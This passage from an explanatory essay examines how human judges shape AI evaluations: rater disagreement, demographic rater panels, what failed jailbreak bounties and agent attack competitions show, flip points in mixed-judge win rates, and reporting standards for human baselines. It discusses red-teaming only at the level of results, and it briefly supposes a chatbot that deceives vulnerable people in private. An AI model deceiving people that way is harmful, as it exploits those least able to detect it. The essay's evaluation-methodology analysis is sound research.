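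Human labellers often disagree. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate the success of 1,000 of the crowd's attacks on a five-point scale. Agreement among the reviewers and the original attacker was low, with a kappa of 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to yes or no, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker.

Some of this disagreement is about facts. Ganguli and colleagues weren't sure that their workers could tell whether instructions for making a weapon would work, and a chemist could judge that better than a vote among workers. Whether a remark demeans a group of people is a different kind of question, and members of that group may notice something that others miss.

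### Whose verdict on harm

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, set out to measure differences between groups of raters. Most datasets have three to five raters per conversation, too few to compare groups. The researchers recruited 123 people in the United States, aiming for equal numbers in 12 groups defined by age and ethnicity. Each person rated the same 350 conversations, in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. The raters answered questions about harm, bias, misinformation and politics.

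Agreement within ethnic groups varied, but which group agreed most depended on the measure. By a standard measure of inter-judge agreement, Latino raters agreed with each other significantly more than other groups did. White raters were the most likely to choose their group's most popular answer, and multiracial raters were the least likely. Aroyo and colleagues also cite Goyal and colleagues, who found that African American and LGBTQ raters judged toxicity differently from raters in neither group.

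These differences matter because researchers usually reduce several ratings to one majority label. Suppose that 20% of raters belong to a group that recognises a remark as an insult, and that all of them call it harmful while nobody else does. A panel of three raters drawn at random would label it harmful 10% of the time, a panel of five 6% of the time, and a panel of 100 almost never. Adding raters therefore makes the majority label more likely to exclude the minority's judgment. A developer who trains or tests a model on those labels would then treat the insult as safe.

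Some of the variation between raters is noise, though. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of their 123 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Removing raters for disagreeing with the majority instead would also have excluded sincere minority views.

The pattern of votes can help separate a minority's view from noise. Suppose nobody finds a second remark insulting, but each rater has a 20% chance of marking it as harmful by mistake. Both remarks would get about 20 "harmful" votes from 100 raters, but the 20 members of the group would cast all of those votes for the first remark and only about four for the second. Researchers can see this difference only if they keep the individual ratings, not just the majority label.

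One remedy would be to flag an output whenever any group's majority finds it harmful, but this would also flag more harmless outputs. If each of 12 groups has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless output, and their errors are independent, at least one group will flag it 46% of the time. Small groups make such errors more likely. After the removals, Aroyo and colleagues had 104 raters, an average of fewer than nine for each of the 12 planned groups. Members of the same demographic group also differ in their opinions, and the researchers treat age, gender and ethnicity as stand-ins for experiences that are hard to measure.

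*STAR* (2024) matches people to the question more narrowly. When an attack concerned a demographic group, members of that group made half the attempts and outsiders made the other half. This design can show whether belonging to a group makes someone better at finding harm directed at it. The researchers also matched the labellers, using experts for questions in their field. Two people labelled each output, and a third, chosen by the same rules, arbitrated. A matched arbitrator makes outsiders less likely to outvote the people concerned, but the result can then depend on one person.

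Matching also burdens the people it is meant to protect. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 members of stereotyped groups spent up to 45 minutes trying to get harmful answers from a model. Of their 82 attempts, 52 succeeded and 14 were ambiguous. They rated the effort and mental demand as high, and one asked to stop ten minutes early. Twenty people are too few to estimate how often such attacks work in general, but these participants found the model's weaknesses easily.

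### What "nobody broke it" supports

Testers' failure to break a system sets an upper limit on the chance that similar testers would succeed, but that limit is often loose. If the 183 active bounty testers had equal and independent chances of success, their failure rules out, with 95% confidence, only chances above about 1.6% per tester. Even if the true chance were a tenth of that, 1,000 such testers would have an 80% chance of at least one success. The calculation doesn't apply to better testers who weren't invited.

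NIST argues that competitions give a better idea of how defences will hold up against real adversaries. In some ways, competitions test defences more harshly than real attacks do. Dziemian and colleagues let attackers see the whole conversation and the exact action they had to cause, and Anthropic's public challenge told people immediately whether an answer was detailed enough. But a real attacker may have months to work and more than $15,000 to gain. Sharma and colleagues accept that larger incentives might have produced stronger attacks.

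Rewards have risen since then. In July 2026, OpenAI doubled its top payment for a universal jailbreak in biology to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Its testers apply to join a private programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Outsiders can therefore interpret a lack of successes only if OpenAI publishes how many people tried and for how long.

A clean result also goes out of date as testers learn and models change. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists five further rounds of the agent competition between early 2026 and August. In October, Gray Swan opened its largest yet, with $300,000 in prizes. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacking agents takes more technical skill than attacking chatbots did, and that fewer people are now able and willing to do it. A fall in successful attacks could therefore mean that models have become safer or that fewer good attackers took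 part.

A finding that nobody broke a system therefore applies only to the testers, budget and period of that test. In Anthropic's bounty, the finding also applied to a prototype that was too strict for ordinary use.

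## What a claim of human-level or superhuman performance must state

A "human-level" AI system may be as good as an average adult, a typical professional or the best living expert. When people judge the performance, the system may also have reached that level according to the average judge, most expert judges or every judge. "Superhuman" is just as vague, because people use it both for beating an average human score and for beating everyone alive.

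Combining the three comparators with the three groups of judges gives nine different claims:

| AI compared with | Average judge | Most expert judges | Every judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average adult | People usually take the AI for a person | Most people skilled at spotting AI can't tell it from an ordinary person | Nobody can tell it from an ordinary person |
| Typical professional | Customers like its work as much as a professional's | Most specialists rate its work as highly as a colleague's | No specialist rates its work lower |
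| Best living expert | It changes people's minds more than champion debaters do | Most specialists prefer its work to the best in their field | No specialist prefers the best human's work |

When students and online workers compared GPT-4.5, given a persona, with one of their peers, they usually picked GPT-4.5 as the human. This roughly supports the top-left claim, although neither group represents adults in general. The finding that an AI moved opinion further than elite debaters did supports the bottom-left claim. *GDPval* comes closest to supporting the claim in the middle of the table, because graders from the same occupation rated the best model's work as at least equal to a professional's in about 74% of comparisons.

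That 74%, however, is a share of comparisons, not of graders. If 40% of experts always choose the AI's work and the other 60% choose it a third of the time, the AI wins 60% of comparisons even though most experts prefer the human's work. To show what most experts prefer, researchers need enough comparisons from each expert to tell whose work that expert prefers.

A single reliable judge can refute any claim in the right-hand column, as detection software has done for several systems that fooled most people.

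An AI that beats the best expert doesn't necessarily beat the average professional, because the judges may not rank the expert above the professional. When the judges were the people being persuaded, elite debaters did change their opinions more than random laypeople did. But general readers of literary prose agreed with one another so little that they might not reliably prefer a prizewinner's passage to a competent amateur's.

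### When a different mix of judges reverses the result

If researchers know how each group of judges voted, they can work out the result for any mix of those groups:

overall win rate = s₁ × r₁ + s₂ × r₂ + … + sₙ × rₙ

The AI's overall win rate is the average of its win rates with each group of judges, weighted by each group's share of the judges. In the literary comparison, trained readers chose the prompted AI's excerpt as better written about 27% of the time, and general readers chose it about 57% of the time. If trained readers make up a share s of the judges, the AI's win rate is about 57% − 30% × s. It falls to 50% when s is about 24%, the flip point at which the overall preference changes sides. Allowing for sampling error, the flip point could be from about 16% to 32%.

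A pooled result would therefore have depended on how many readers of each kind the researchers recruited. Three trained readers and 19 general readers judged each pair, so the AI would have won about 53% of all verdicts. With equal numbers from each group, it would have won about 42%. Chakrabarty and colleagues avoided this problem by reporting the groups separately in their main results.

The flip point also differs greatly between AI models:

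| AI system | Win rate with trained readers | Win rate with general readers | Flip point (share of trained readers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted | 19% | 50% | 1% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 19% | 62% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 43% | 60% | 59% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 58% | 70% | None |

Gemini's flip point of 1% means little, because general readers were almost evenly split and had no clear preference to reverse. Claude's flip point is also uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for its win rate with trained readers runs from 33% to 54%, so those readers may not have preferred the human excerpts. All these models are now old, but the same calculation works for newer ones.

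The fine-tuned AI has no flip point because both groups preferred it. Any mix of the two gives a win rate between 58% and 70%. A claim holds however the groups are weighted if every relevant group's win rate is on the same side of 50%. Each group's confidence interval should also be on that side. Both are here, though the trained readers' interval starts at 52%.

This rule covers only the groups that researchers have tested. Editors trained outside the United States, for instance, might dislike the fine-tuned prose. But even a group that never chose the AI would have to make up 28% of the audience to cancel the general readers' preference, or 13% to cancel the trained readers'.

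In the 2026 persuasion experiments, the AI led in all 49 groups of persuadees that Hackenburg and colleagues examined. Changing the mix of groups, for example by age, could not reverse that lead if each group's result stayed the same.

The mix of tasks can matter as much as the mix of judges. When judging closeness to an author's style, readers chose the fine-tuned AI about 98% of the time for Roxane Gay and 18% of the time for Tony Tulathimutte. These figures combine both reader groups, with general readers giving 63 of the 72 verdicts for each author.

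The formula works for average win rates and average changes of opinion, but not directly for majority votes or for red-teaming that tests whether anyone can break a system.

### Whose verdict should count

How much weight each judge should get depends on how the result will be used. A company that wants to know whether a product will appeal to customers should weight judges by how much they are likely to buy. It should give experts extra weight only if they decide what goes on sale, as literary editors do, or if customers follow their advice.

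Chakrabarty and colleagues apply this reasoning to American copyright law, in which the fair-use test considers how copying affects the market for the original work. They argue that general readers better represent book buyers. This seems right, but the study's general readers were college graduates born in the United States or Britain. They were paid to read short excerpts and did not know that an AI had written some of them. Book buyers choose whole books, see the price and may know that an AI wrote one.

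The researchers also cite a New York Times quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI's passages. This suggests that the general readers' preference isn't limited to Prolific participants, although people who take a newspaper quiz about AI writing aren't typical book buyers either.

An average over the whole population can understate the danger of deception, because a fraudster can choose whom to target. Suppose a chatbot fools 10% of people 90% of the time and everyone else 20% of the time. The average is 27%, but a fraudster who can find the vulnerable people will succeed 90% of the time. When a fake is public, one skilled judge can protect others by exposing it, but skilled judges can't protect someone who is talking to the chatbot in private.

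Clients and specialists can both be relevant judges of whether AI can replace a professional. A client's opinion helps predict whether the AI will get the work, and a specialist's helps show whether the work is correct. Averaging the two could hide a serious problem. If patients prefer an AI's advice 80% of the time and doctors find it worse 80% of the time, weighting the two groups equally gives a tie.

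Safety tests should represent the people most likely to cause harm, including the most capable of them. If a company compares a model's knowledge of biological weapons with that of poorly motivated experts, the experts will score too low and the model will look more dangerous than it is. In an advertisement, the same comparison would make the model look more useful than it is. Researchers should name the target population before they see the results, so that they can't choose the group that gives the answer they want.

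### What reports of human performance leave out

The human baseline, the score of the people an AI is compared with, is often poorly documented. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues, who found that studies often used small samples or samples chosen for convenience, and didn't report uncertainty. People and models sometimes answered different sets of questions.

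More recently, *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks that ask questions about images. About half gave no human baseline, and another 28% gave a human score without saying how many people took part. Only one mentioned a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution.

Kang and colleagues measured how much test conditions affect comparisons between people and AI. They showed people images from ten benchmarks, either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and gave the question either before or after the image. Accuracy was 66.9% when people glimpsed the image before seeing the question, and 81.0% when they saw the question first and had unlimited time. Of the 20 AI models tested, 13 beat people in the first condition, but only 6 did in the second.

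An 80-millisecond glimpse would be an unfair baseline for most purposes, so that contrast exaggerates the problem. But even with unlimited viewing time, accuracy differed by about five points between people who saw the question before the image and people who saw it afterwards. How the images were displayed probably mattered too. On one benchmark that asks about small details, the published human score was 99%, but people in the new study, who saw small images and couldn't zoom in, reached at most 61%.

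### Reporting standards

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, for tests of whether AI models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They developed it with feedback from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard covers only one field, but much of it would apply to any comparison of AI with people.

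When people grade the answers, developers should report how many graders they used, what qualifications the graders had and how they recruited them. They should also say whether the graders knew which answers came from AI, how often the graders agreed with each other and how the developers resolved disagreements. For a human baseline, developers should report how many people took the test, what expertise they had, how the developers recruited them, and how much time, help and pay they received. They should also give the participants' scores with a measure of uncertainty and describe any differences between the human and AI versions of the test.

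McCaslin and colleagues want developers to specify the kind of expert because "expert" alone could include people whose expertise has little to do with the risk. A microbiologist, for example, may know how to grow bacteria but have no experience with viruses. The standard assesses only how well a developer reports a test, so a badly designed test can still score highly if the developer describes it fully.

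In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by at least one report, and seven were met by none. The companies had published these reports before the standard existed, so the results show what was missing from common practice, not that the companies broke agreed rules.

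Google DeepMind's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other sources, Gemini was ahead of the experts on three tests and plausibly level with them on the other three. The original report showed that the model had improved, but not that it performed at about the level of experts.

However, the added scores weren't entirely comparable. On a virology test, the experts had to find all the correct answers to each question, while Gemini had to find only one. OpenAI's o1 and o3 both scored 59% on the easier version, but 35% and 44% respectively on the harder one. A human baseline can mislead readers unless people and the AI do the same task.

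### Comparing AI with everyone

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) try to define "human" more broadly in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. They propose testing AI systems and people on ten cognitive abilities, including memory, reasoning and social cognition. Their human sample would represent adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to finishing high school in the United States. They exclude people with less schooling because many real tasks use abilities that people develop through formal education.

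Each system would get a percentile for each ability. A system at the median would do at least as well as half the people in the sample, and one at the 99th percentile would do at least as well as 99% of them. Burnell and colleagues accept that no practical sample would capture the full range of human ability. For instance, a random sample of 1,000 people has only about a 1% chance of including someone with a level of skill found in one in 100,000 people.

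A system at the 99th percentile of adults could be worse than every professional. If one adult in 500 practises a profession, and all of them are better at its tasks than everyone else, they make up the top 0.2% of adults and all rank above the system. Claims about professional work must therefore compare the system with professionals, even if the sample of the general population is well drawn.

Romero and colleagues have a more ambitious aim, which is to compare AI with the whole world's population. They start with the share of people in an existing sample who answered a question correctly. They describe that sample and the world's population to a language model, which estimates the share of the world that would answer correctly, p. They convert that share into a difficulty level:

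L = −log_B(p)

If the base B is 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and one that only one in 100 can answer is at level 2. The researchers found that different abilities would need different bases, from about 1 for comprehension to 32 for tasks involving a large volume of material. A base near 1 means that questions rated much harder were hardly any harder for people, so the levels are of little use for comparing AI with them.

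The researchers tested the method by giving language models the results of one subgroup and having them estimate the results of the full sample. On a reasoning test, the estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 points if the subgroup's results had been used unchanged.

It did much worse on an international school test of maths and science, with an average error of 12 to 16 points. The estimates correlated with the real results at about 0.5 to 0.7, compared with about 0.83 for the unadjusted subgroup results, so the adjustment seems to have made the ranking of questions less accurate.

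Neither check tested an estimate for the whole world, for which no real results exist. The method is also least convincing for rare skills. Rates of one person in 100 and one in 1,000 are a full level apart when the base is 10, but they differ by less than one percentage point. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that language models have Western biases and that errors grow with cultural distance. For now, the method looks more useful for planning a human study than for replacing one.

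Both proposals concern the people the AI is compared with, so researchers must still choose judges for work that has no answer key. They could have a language model predict how other groups of judges would vote, but they would first have to test its predictions against real votes from those groups.

### Cost, scarce experts and moving goalposts

The expense of human studies is a serious obstacle to using a worldwide sample or long professional tasks. It is much less of an obstacle to reporting how a study was done, since developers already know whom they recruited and what they paid. McCaslin and colleagues found that a few sentences were enough for many of their criteria.

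Expert verdicts can also cost less than people assume. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid trained readers $75 for ten comparisons of writing quality, so all 720 verdicts cost about $5,400. A smaller check would often be enough. A hundred verdicts would cost $750 and have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, or somewhat more because one person's verdicts tend to resemble each other. A sample of that size would easily have shown that trained readers disagreed with general readers about the prompted AI.

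Some human baselines are impractical whatever the budget, because hardly any suitable experts exist or the law restricts who may see the test. In such cases, McCaslin and colleagues accept a report without a human baseline if the developer explains why and offers another comparison. For instance, a panel of specialists could decide in advance what score would be worrying. A developer could also compare its model with a stronger one, but if every company does this, the accepted level of danger can gradually rise.

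Reports should say how many suitable experts exist as well as how many took part, because a small panel can still represent a small field. If ten of a field's 12 experts take part, their verdicts describe the field well, whereas ten doctors can't represent all doctors.

The table separates nine claims, so a success on one still counts when someone asks about another. If general readers prefer an AI's writing to human writing and trained readers later prefer the human writing, the first result stands, but it doesn't support the stronger claim about trained readers. This helps answer supporters of AI who sometimes object that critics will demand better judges every time a system succeeds.

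Developers can also change their standards after a test by deciding that a worrying score doesn't matter. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to state beforehand what result would change their conclusion, and to register that statement publicly or with a trusted outsider. Reed and colleagues examined three company reports, and none stated such conditions concretely. Critics could make the same commitment by naming the comparator, judges and win rate that would convince them.

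### A short reporting list

A claim of human-level performance should name the comparator, state the question that judges answered, and include the details in the table below. The last column gives those details for the writing-quality results of the literary comparison after fine-tuning.

| Detail | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Where the judges came from and how many took part | 28 trained readers from leading American writing programmes and 516 general readers from Prolific |
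| Skill | What the judges know about the subject and about AI | Creative writing training for one group and a college degree for the other; knowledge of AI not used to select either |
| Pay | The amount, and whether it depended on speed or accuracy | $7.50 per comparison for trained readers and about $15 an hour for general readers |
| Blinding | What judges knew, and whether they could guess the source | No labels and a random order; a detector recognised 3% of the AI excerpts |
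| Control items | How judges did on pairs with a known answer | Checks on effort instead: written reasons and at least 30 seconds per comparison |
| Results by group | Each group's result and its uncertainty | AI chosen by 58% of trained readers' verdicts (52% to 64%) and 70% of general readers' (68% to 72%) |
| Agreement | How often judges in each group agreed | Kappa of 0.67 among trained readers and 0.12 among general readers |
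| Date | When the judging took place and which AI version was tested | Fine-tuned GPT-4o, in a paper from 2025 |
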